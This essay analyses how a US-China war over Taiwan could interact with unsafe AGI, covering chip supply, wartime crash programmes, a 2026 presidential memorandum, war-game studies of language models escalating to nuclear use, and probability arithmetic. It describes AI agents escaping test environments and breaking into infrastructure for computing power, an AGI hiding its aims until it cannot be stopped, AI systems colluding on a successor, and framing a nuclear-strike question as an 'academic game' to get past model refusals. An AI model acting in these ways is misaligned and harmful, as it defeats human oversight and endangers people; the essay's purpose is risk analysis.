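The main constraint would probably be chips, not electricity. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that AI companies are already short of chips rather than power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. If new chips stopped arriving, some of the power stations and data centers intended for them would go unused.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that the war would also leave world output 9.6% lower after a year, a loss of about $10.6 trillion, with falls of 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States. Jacobs cites an older industry report that put the American loss at 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving. Bloomberg Economics warns that its estimate could be too low because it leaves out Chinese bans on mineral exports and because American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI.

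A stock market crash could do more damage to AI companies than the chip shortage. They borrow and raise money on the expectation of rapid growth, and without new chips they could not grow as planned, so some might fail. But their chips would still exist and be more valuable because nobody could replace them. A richer company or the government could buy them, so a financial crisis might change who controlled the chips more than how many there were.

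Physical attacks would be a greater threat to the existing stock. Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland. Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in March 2026 suggests this may be optimistic, at least for data centres near the fighting. If attacks destroyed 30 of the 100 units in the earlier example and developers gained 30 new ones, they would still have 100 at the end of the year. With software three times as efficient, their effective computing power would still triple, as long as they had electricity. To stop AI development by force, an attacker would have to destroy most of the large data centres or keep the power off for a long time, which would mean a much bigger war than the one Bloomberg Economics describes.

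### Wartime crash programmes

The American synthetic rubber programme of the Second World War began with a similar shortage. In early 1942 Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about 90% of the United States' natural rubber supply. The government rationed tyres, paid for new factories and persuaded rival companies to share their patents. Synthetic rubber production rose from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944.

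Replacing TSMC would be harder than replacing natural rubber was, because chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber and a rubber plant was much simpler than a fab. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it can't quickly increase production. Even so, forecasts based on how long companies take to build fabs in peacetime may underestimate how fast a government could build them in a war.

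The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a state programme to build AGI. It cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Its managers could take scarce materials ahead of almost anyone else, and when copper ran short they borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make magnets. They also simultaneously built factories for several methods of producing bomb fuel, because waiting to find out which worked best would have taken too long.

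This haste and secrecy made the work more dangerous. Workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know what they were making, and the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that they had stored uranium in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The scientists had to persuade the army to let them explain the danger to the workers. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was used without a full test explosion of its design, partly because there was so little uranium to spare.

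But caution sometimes prevailed over haste, and in one case it also saved time. The chemical company DuPont insisted on leaving extra room for fuel in the first large plutonium reactor, although some physicists thought this was a waste of time. When the reactor shut down soon after starting in 1944 because of an unexpected effect, adding fuel in the extra space got it working again.

The Manhattan Project also continued after its original purpose was gone. American leaders had feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied scientists had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, where the project designed its bombs, but almost everyone else stayed. An AGI programme that began during a war might be just as hard to stop once the enemy no longer seemed close to building AGI.

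### What a government could do with AI companies

The American government could build an AI project from resources that companies already have. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to fill military orders before all others, which could include orders for chips or data-centre capacity. A 2010 Chinese law lets the state requisition civilian property for national defence. Either government could also move researchers from commercial work to military projects.

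Merging companies could help the leading project even more. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation, assumes that an invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American developers by a factor of 12 to 18. It also assumes that the government gives the leading company its rivals' chips, which immediately increases its computing power 2.5 times. In the earlier example, that increase would take a year in peacetime.

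Suppose the largest American project has 40 of the country's 100 units. After a year of peace it would have 100. If the government merged it with its rivals at the start of a war, after a year it would have all 130 of the country's units, even though the country would have far fewer than in peacetime. After two years, however, the project would have 250 units in peacetime and only 160 in war. War is therefore most likely to bring AGI closer just after a merger.

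A full merger is an extreme case. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and giving all of them to researchers would mean closing services that businesses and the armed forces use. The chips are also in different data centres, and combining the companies' staff and software might take months. But even a partial merger could make up for much of the first year's chip shortage.

War would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate change. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to restore the main military contacts only in November 2023. If a visit could disrupt military talks for more than a year, a war would almost certainly end any exchange of safety research, and neither side could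 trust the other's promise to stop a dangerous project.

### Military AI in Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly armies adopt AI when it solves an urgent problem. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target, so a drone can finish its attack after losing contact. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units at the front tell developers what works, and new versions can reach them within weeks.

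This is weak evidence that war speeds up AGI. The drones use small programs on cheap chips to recognise and follow vehicles, and better target recognition does little to help build a system that can do most cognitive tasks. The drones are stronger evidence that an army under pressure will let a machine take over part of a task when the human operator has become the weak point.

American forces used more general systems in the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said in March that AI tools helped staff sort through large amounts of data and cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. He also said people would always make the final decision on what to strike. According to press reports, the tools included Anthropic's Claude, a language model of the kind companies hope to develop into AGI.

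At the time, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which did not want the armed forces to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not let a supplier set such limits. An AI company that tried to restrain its government during a much larger war over Taiwan would probably face more pressure.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump set out rules for military and intelligence uses of AI on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. He ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and gave officials 120 days to speed up purchasing, so that staff would have models as good as those sold to the public.

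Some of the other orders would also make wartime mobilization easier. Officials had to plan secure computing centres for the next generation of AI and set up a reserve of outside experts the government could call on. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and must now review it every year.

The rule on suppliers matters most for loss of control. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a company from withdrawing its model during a battle. But a developer that found a dangerous fault would also need the government's approval to fix it, and officers who relied on the system might be reluctant to agree. In most cases, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

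Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as part of a broader effort to speed up AI and roll back Biden-era oversight requirements.

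These descriptions leave out much of the memorandum, in which Trump also required military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. He ordered officials to draw up standard methods for testing AI and plan a test range. He also told agencies to prioritize research on these problems, although this partly depends on funding. Trump ordered faster adoption and better testing together, but did not specify which should take priority if a war left no time for both.

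### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used war games to study how language models would behave in a crisis. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models in three starting scenarios. Eight simulated nations, controlled by the models, interacted over 14 turns, each representing a day. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

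In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then simultaneously and secretly chose their actions, which could differ from what they had announced. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and showed the change only to the player whose action it was.

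Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, or went further in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a very aggressive action. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

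GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying because real crises often have deadlines. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. He also ran a competition that one side would win, which may have encouraged the models to fight for victory instead of compromising.

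Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got less alarming results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by asking models for advice on single decisions. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. They varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts and put each one to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

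In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

A small risk in each decision can become a large one over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would have about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns. This is still far below the rates in Payne's games, so differences in the two studies' models and rules probably also contributed to their different results.

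The models' inconsistency may matter more than their aggression. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts, though only the order of the options changed. Three of the models recommended nuclear options more often when the prompt also described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. Seven of the eight recommended them most often when advising North Korea. That might be sensible strategy or a stereotype, and there is no way to tell which from the experiment.

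*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested how language affects a model's willingness to recommend a nuclear strike. In the test scenario, two invented countries compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. After nine fixed rounds of escalation, a model chooses the nuclear-armed country's last move. Some of the nine models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine took part when Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A safety refusal may therefore offer little protection if military software describes the same decision differently.

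None of these experiments shows what an AI adviser would do in a real war. The models had little information beyond a short description of the crisis, and nobody had trained them for the job. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But officers under pressure may still rely on AI to list options or predict the enemy's next move, and these experiments suggest that such advice can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis.

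### Reasons to expect less AGI or safer AI

An army has good reason to reject an AI adviser that gives different answers to the same question, because an unpredictable system can kill the soldiers who depend on it. Military spending could therefore fund research on reliability that companies would otherwise neglect. Armies also find many faults quickly because they use their systems every day.

But this only works for failures that an army can survive and learn from. Engineers can improve a drone that misses its target, but they may not get a second chance with an AGI that hides its aims until people can no longer stop it. Such a system might also pass every reliability test, because it would do its assigned work well until it had a reason to stop.

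War might also draw money away from AGI. In 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of its uranium project. Germany went on to spend heavily on rockets. Leaders fighting over Taiwan might likewise choose drones, cyberweapons and missile defence over an AGI that might take another five years. Their choice would depend on whether they believed AGI could be ready in time. In the same war, the United States decided to build the bomb after scientists persuaded Roosevelt's government that it could be.

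It can also be hard to keep military research narrow. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic general-purpose computers, to speed up the calculations for aiming artillery. The engineers finished it after World War II ended, and one of its first jobs was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. A language model an army developed to plan supplies or write software could likewise have many other uses.

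State control could make AI more secure. AI companies can't yet keep out the most capable foreign spies, but an army could guard data centres, vet staff and disconnect important systems from the internet. These measures would make it harder for China to steal an American model or for a criminal group to misuse one. The memorandum already offers companies help with vetting and security. But outsiders would learn less about accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR investigated and published its findings, which a secret wartime project might not allow.

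Merging companies would also end the competition between them. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which each team knows only its own capability. In their model, merging five teams into two national projects would cut the chance of disaster from 44% to 33%, even if war raised the teams' enmity from 0.5 to 1. If the race had only two teams to begin with, the same rise in enmity would increase the chance from 19% to 33%. War could therefore make development safer if it replaced many competing companies with a few well-run state projects, but not if it only made two existing rivals more hostile.

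### When war makes unsafe AGI more likely

The chance that someone deploys unsafe AGI by a given date is the chance that someone deploys AGI by then, multiplied by the chance that it is unsafe if deployed. War could lower the first chance and raise the second. Suppose that in peace there is a 60% chance that AGI is deployed within ten years and a 30% chance that it is unsafe if deployed, which gives an overall risk of 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%. If war raised the chance that it is unsafe to 50%, the overall risk would be higher than in peace as long as the chance of deployment stayed above 36%. The risk would be 22.5% if the chance of deployment fell to 45%, and 15% if it fell to 30%.

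The first figure would fall only a little if AGI was already close. In the earlier example, developers who needed three times their present effective computing power would get it in about seven months in peace or ten in war. If they needed a thousand times as much, it would take about three and a half years in peace and almost five and a half in war, not counting worn-out chips. A war that began when AGI was close would therefore put governments under great pressure to finish building AGI, but would give researchers little extra time to make it safe.

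The value of a delay also depends on what safety researchers could do during it. If they kept their jobs and their access to chips, a two-year shortage could give them time to catch up. If governments moved them to weapons projects, the delay might achieve little, and developers would have many untested ideas to try as soon as new chips arrived.

A war would be most likely to reduce the risk if it destroyed most advanced chipmaking for many years while AGI was still far away, or if it frightened the survivors into a firm agreement to limit AI. It would most likely increase the risk if it was short, left the large data centres standing and persuaded leaders that AGI would decide the next war. A short war seems more likely than a long one, since Bloomberg Economics thinks the fighting might plausibly last a few months. But hostility and secrecy could last much longer. In 1946 Congress restricted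 the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit nuclear testing until 1963.

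## Sequences of events in which both dangers occur

A compound scenario is a sequence of events in which both a war and unsafe AGI occur. The order matters because it determines how much time and how many options people have left when the second danger appears. A war long before AGI might give researchers time to make AGI safe, while a war just before AGI would mainly add pressure to hurry. If powerful AI came first, leaders might start a war over something it had done or that they feared it would do.

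A scenario in which both disasters occur can't be more likely than its least likely step. The steps matter as much as the disasters themselves, because stopping any one step prevents at least one of the disasters.

### War before AGI

Suppose China blockades Taiwan after an election there, and American and Chinese ships are soon fighting. AI has nothing to do with either government's decision. The table lists the events that follow.

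| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The war cuts off most Taiwanese chips but leaves American data centres intact. | The two sides settle quickly, or attacks also destroy data centres and power stations. |
| American leaders conclude that they could build AGI in time to affect the war or its aftermath. | They doubt it and spend the money on drones and missile defence. |
| The government merges the leading AI projects and sets a deadline. | Companies or Congress resist, or the merger takes longer than the war. |
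| Tests suggest that the new system is hiding its aims, but officials deploy it anyway. | Someone has the authority to stop the deployment and uses it. |
| People lose control of the system. | The warning was a false alarm, or engineers can still shut the system down. |

The merger could do lasting harm even if it succeeded. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the American government takes computing power from the trailing companies and gives it to the leader. In the more hopeful of its two endings, this gives the leader enough of a margin to slow down and build a safer system. A country can gain a margin this way only once. If it had already merged its projects to win a war and used the gain to go faster, it could not merge them again to make time to fix a serious problem that a test later revealed.

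### Whether a war is likely to come first

Most AI forecasts assume that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would be largely about AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has so much more computing power. Sosis, a blogger who claims no expertise on China, thinks a war could easily start for other reasons, before leaders on either side take AGI seriously.

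Many forecasters once expected AGI around 2027, which left little time for a war over Taiwan to start first for unrelated reasons. Later dates for AGI leave more time. If the chance of such a war were a steady 3% a year, the cumulative chance would be about 6% over two years and 22% over eight.

Sosis points to China's military build-up, including special barges for landing troops and exercises with civilian ferries, and to Xi's probable wish to take Taiwan in his lifetime. When Sosis wrote, a prediction market gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, which Sosis thought slightly high. American intelligence agencies have since concluded that China does not plan to invade that year. But Sosis's argument doesn't depend on an invasion by 2027, and a war might not begin with a decision in Beijing or Taipei. Sacks and Stares warn in *The Next Taiwan Crisis* that disputes in the South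 or East China Sea or on the Korean Peninsula could lead to fighting in the Taiwan Strait.

AGI could also arrive sooner than Sosis assumes. Sosis first wrote that the *AI 2027* forecasters now expected AI to take off in the 2030s, then corrected this after one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected. Only some of them had a median date that late, and even a median in the early 2030s leaves a large chance that AGI comes before then.

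If Sosis is right, a forecast that ignores war is a forecast of when AGI will arrive if peace lasts. Sosis wants forecasters to say so, estimate the chance of war and work out separate dates for AGI in wartime. To prepare, governments would need rules for testing and deploying AI, and staff to enforce them, before a war began, because few officials would have time to write such rules during one.

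American negotiators would also need to know how valuable chips were. China could use a blockade to demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology, and Sosis thinks American leaders who did not expect AGI might not value these highly. A settlement that granted such demands could end a war over Taiwan but narrow the gap between the two countries in the AI race.

Sosis's argument also affects the case against racing. If a war began over Taiwanese politics, American restraint on AI would have done little to prevent it. But the war could still lead a government to build AGI in a hurry, so war and unsafe AGI can be linked even if the AI race never causes a war.

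### An attack on the side that is ahead

Now suppose the two countries are still at peace when an American company's AI takes over most of the company's research. Chinese spies report that a year's work now takes a month. Beijing has to decide whether the report is right, whether AGI would be decisive and whether there is still time to stop it. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger warned that misunderstandings are likely because each side is acting on expectations about the future. He thinks some of the fears about AGI are "self-induced".

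A disagreement over what counts as AGI could determine whether a government uses force. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which players recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first state to get it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

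If Beijing decided to act, blockading Taiwan would be a poor way to stop a project that was almost finished. On the figures used earlier, a blockade would delay a project seven months from AGI by only about three months, and it would give the Americans a reason to hurry. The delay would be longer if AGI were several years away, but Chinese leaders would then have less reason to risk a war. Sabotage or missile strikes on data centres could do more to stop a nearly finished project.

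Washington would then have to choose between repairing the damage cautiously and rushing to finish. It might use an untested system to defend networks or plan strikes, because waiting would give China time to attack again. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* uses the term "suicide region" for the period when fear of a rival outweighs fear of the technology.

This sequence could stop at several points. Beijing might hear about the breakthrough too late, or prefer to steal the model. Sabotage might succeed without provoking a war, and the delay could give safety researchers more time. American leaders might respond to an attack by offering a joint pause, though this would be politically difficult. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for such moments whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They aim to prevent a strategic disaster and keep as many long-term options open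 as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

### A break-in mistaken for a deliberate attack

An AI system could also cause a crisis by doing something nobody ordered. Suppose Chinese ships are surrounding Taiwan for an exercise and American forces are on alert. An AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The agent breaks into the computers that run a port used by the Chinese navy. It is looking for more computing power, and its goal is unrelated to Taiwan.

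Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to an American data centre within hours, but this evidence wouldn't show whether anyone had ordered it, so they could still misjudge the attack. If the company said its agent had acted alone, Beijing might take this for a cover story. American officials who denied everything before hearing from the company would look dishonest once the evidence came out.

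A deliberate attack could look much like an accident. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a simulation in which a Chinese cyber campaign disrupts American ports to delay troops and supplies. Even a three-day disruption could matter, because leaders would be trying to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. Officials who expected such a campaign would find it hard to recognise an accident.

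*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise that studied how American officials might respond to an attack when they don't know who is behind it. Current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

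In every run, the players debated who was responsible for the attack before they knew. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour a more aggressive response.

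A mistake about who was responsible could therefore lead to both disasters. A government that wrongly blamed China would risk a war and lose the partner it most needed to contain the AI. But if the agent broke into a port and then stopped, the war would be the only disaster. Unsafe AGI would follow only if the agent were an AGI that kept spreading, or if the war pushed a government into deploying AGI too soon.

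An AI error has reportedly already brought American forces close to acting against a Chinese ship. *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* (Al Bayan, 2026) summarises an analysis in the *National Interest*, an American magazine, of an incident on 26 September. An intelligence report produced with the help of AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials found out that the claim was false. Although no AI attacked anything, the incident shows that a false report can lead forces to prepare for action before someone checks it.

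An accident can be dangerous even if everyone knows whose system caused it. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a war game at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Players acting as Chinese commanders thought they were being cautious, but an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing soldiers. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the Chinese players received intelligence that Trump was close to announcing an alliance with the island. The two sides were soon on the brink of war.

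The most helpful way to prevent this would be for a company to quickly admit what its agent had done and share its records so that both governments could check them. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country can manage crises set off by autonomous agents alone. It suggests building on the two presidents' agreement in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would not help identify a hacker, but it shows that the two governments can agree on some limits to AI.

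Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to better defend critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures could limit the damage while investigators looked for the cause.

Decision-makers might need more time than a crisis allows to work out what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond.

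### One disaster without the other

A war over Taiwan could delay AGI for years without making it less safe, especially if it destroyed the island's fabs while AGI was still far away. Estimates of the damage vary widely. Sosis cites one report that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a 2022 prediction that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

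The first delay would allow a fairly quick recovery, while the second would outlast nearly all the AI chips in use today. Either delay would prevent a later AGI disaster only if researchers could use the time to make AGI safer.

Unsafe AGI without a war might require fewer government decisions, since careless competition between companies could be enough to produce it. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, for example, American hackers attack a Chinese AI project after China steals an American model, and both countries move forces around Taiwan, but they never go to war. The leading American company keeps racing despite evidence that its AI has the wrong goals. American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace agreement that removes the danger of war, but they also design a joint successor, which eventually kills almost everyone.

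### What players did in simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a game for exploring how a race to advanced AI might go. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams representing the United States, China and two AI companies.

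In each turn, which covered two years, a team chose up to two policy actions and decided what AI research to do. Teams could keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often using dice. The most advanced technology in the game, "radically transformative AI", included AGI.

The teams usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. In "quite a few" games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the other from reaching AGI. Careless development could provoke such an attack, especially by China when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. These games support the idea that unsafe AI development can make war more likely before anyone has lost control of an AI.

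Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AGI jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. Some hastily drafted agreements ended in cyberattacks or military conflict in the last few minutes of the game. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on how to check compliance.

Taiwan came up often in the games but seldom decided the result. When players used military force before the end of a game, they usually did so in a conflict over Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. Cutting off chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the world less stable. Several teams often reached AGI on the final turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and the story ended badly if any system was unsafe. The facilitators say the games made them much more worried about a war caused by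 fears over AI.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, but the scenario does not report how often players fought over Taiwan. Its treatment of Taiwan is therefore better evidence of what the project found plausible than of what players tended to do. The scenario does not reach war, but it describes only one path with two endings.

RAND's Breakwater game deals more directly with attacks on a rival's AI. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026), RAND's overview of the game, explains that the designers want to know when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses. Breakwater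 may help to test the sequence in which a lagging state attacks, but it has not yet shown how likely that sequence is.

### Why the frequency of an outcome is not its probability

A game's results depend heavily on what its designers and facilitators believe. If the trailing bloc attacked in a third of all games, it would not follow that the chance of such an attack in a real race is one in three.

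*Beyond human control* (2025) describes an Intelligence Rising game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If China had then invaded, the result would have depended partly on the moderator's view of export controls, even though their effect is one of the things we would want to learn from the game.

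The same problem affects the risk from AI. If a facilitator decides that an AGI is safe on a die roll of 4, 5 or 6, and one team builds AGI in each game, about half of the games will end in disaster. Playing a thousand more would only confirm the odds the facilitator chose. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, rogue agents attacked in all four runs because RAND had written the attack into the scenario.

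The players are also unlike the leaders they represent. In at least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. Of the 35 games played in person or tied to a particular country, 21 were in Britain and only one was in Asia (Singapore). Few of the players are likely to have known much about how Chinese leaders make decisions.

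Players lose nothing by starting a simulated war. They may also attack near the end of a game because they have no later turns to worry about, while real leaders would have to live with the consequences. This may partly explain the frequent fighting in the closing minutes.

The study is limited even as a record of the games. Its three facilitators helped design the game, shared their experiences with one another and wrote the paper. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these sources of bias. The paper also gives few exact counts of events.

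Games are more useful for finding out what a decision depends on. The Robot Insurgency players needed to know who was behind the attack, and RAND could test how much this mattered by telling only half of the groups at the start. If the groups that had to guess were much more willing to confront China, this would be evidence that faster attribution makes war less likely. We would still not know how often an AI will break into another country's networks during a crisis.

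## The probability of war, of unsafe AGI and of both

We can't estimate the probability of a war over Taiwan or of unsafe AGI from war games, and published forecasts disagree widely. But a few rules of probability let us work out what follows from any estimates a person accepts. They also help us distinguish the claim that the two disasters tend to happen together from the claim that a policy such as racing makes each of them more likely. The second claim can be true even if the disasters are barely correlated.

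### Joint and conditional probability

Let W be a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and U the deployment of unsafe AGI, both within the same period, such as the next ten years. The joint probability is the chance that both happen:

P(W and U) = P(W) × P(U given W)

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of unsafe AGI in the cases where there is also a war. The formula holds whichever disaster comes first, because "given" doesn't mean that the war caused the unsafe AGI or even came before it.

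The two events are independent if learning that one had happened would not change the estimated chance of the other. P(U given W) is then the same as P(U), and the joint probability is just P(W) × P(U). If unsafe AGI is likelier in the cases with a war, the dependence is positive. If it is less likely in those cases, the dependence is negative. Correlation measures the dependence on a scale from −1 to 1:

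Correlation = [P(W and U) − P(W) × P(U)] ÷ √[P(W) × (1 − P(W)) × P(U) × (1 − P(U))]

The chance of at least one disaster is:

P(W or U) = P(W) + P(U) − P(W and U)

The subtraction is necessary because adding the two probabilities counts the cases with both disasters twice.

The separate probabilities of war, P(W), and unsafe AGI, P(U), are enough to set limits on the probability of both. It can't be higher than the smaller of the two, or lower than either zero or P(W) + P(U) − 1. If war has a 20% chance and unsafe AGI a 30% chance, the chance of both is between 0% and 20%, and the chance of at least one is between 30% and 50%. Multiplying 20% by 30% gives a 6% chance of both, and therefore a 44% chance of at least one, but this makes the substantial assumption that the two risks are independent.

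### An example with racing and restraint

The figures in the next table are invented, on the assumption that racing raises both risks. War makes unsafe AGI more likely in the first row, for instance because governments rush, and less likely in the second, for instance because chips run out.

| Policy | War | Unsafe AGI if no war | Unsafe AGI if war | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
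| Racing, war raises AI risk | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Racing, war lowers AI risk | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Restraint | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.235 |

In the first row, the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. The chance of at least one is the chance of war plus the chance of unsafe AGI without war, or 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.275 = 0.42.

This second figure is the same in both racing rows because a war is already one disaster, whatever it then does to AI. Someone who wants to avoid both disasters therefore doesn't have to settle whether a war would speed up or slow down dangerous AI. Once a war has started, though, the answer matters a great deal, because it determines whether the chance of also getting unsafe AGI is 40% or 10%.

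The joint probability can also mislead on its own. The second and third rows both give a 2% chance of both disasters, but the chance of at least one is 42% under racing and 23.5% under restraint. The joint probabilities match only because, in the racing row, war makes unsafe AGI less likely.

In the first row, war and unsafe AGI are four times as likely to occur together under racing as under restraint. Racing doubles the chance of war, and it also doubles the chance of unsafe AGI if there is a war, from 0.20 to 0.40.

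Supporters of racing would dispute the inputs. Suppose a strong American lead deterred China, so that racing cut the chance of war to 0.05, and the other figures in the first row stayed the same. The chance of both would fall to 0.02, as under restraint, and the chance of at least one would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.275, or about 0.31. This is still higher than under restraint, because most of the danger in the example comes from unsafe AGI in peacetime. If a lead also allowed more time for safety work and cut the peacetime risk to 0.10, the chance of at least one disaster would be 0.145, and racing would be the safer policy. The formulas can't be used to determine which of these inputs are right.

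### A shared policy

War and unsafe AGI could be linked because one policy affects both, even if neither affects the other. Suppose that racing, compared with restraint, doubles the chance of war from 0.10 to 0.20 and the chance of unsafe AGI from 0.15 to 0.30, and that the two events are independent under either policy. Racing then raises the chance of both from 0.015 to 0.06, and the chance of at least one from 0.235 to 0.44.

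An observer who doesn't know which policy the United States will choose, and thinks each equally likely, would give war a probability of 0.15, unsafe AGI 0.225, and both together 0.0375, the average of 0.015 and 0.06 under the two policies. If war and unsafe AGI were independent, the probability of both would be 0.15 × 0.225 = 0.03375. The correlation between them is only about 0.025.

The observer would therefore learn very little about AI from news of a war. The news would raise the probability of a racing policy to two-thirds and the estimated chance of unsafe AGI from 22.5% to 25%. Yet racing quadruples the chance of both disasters and nearly doubles the chance of at least one.

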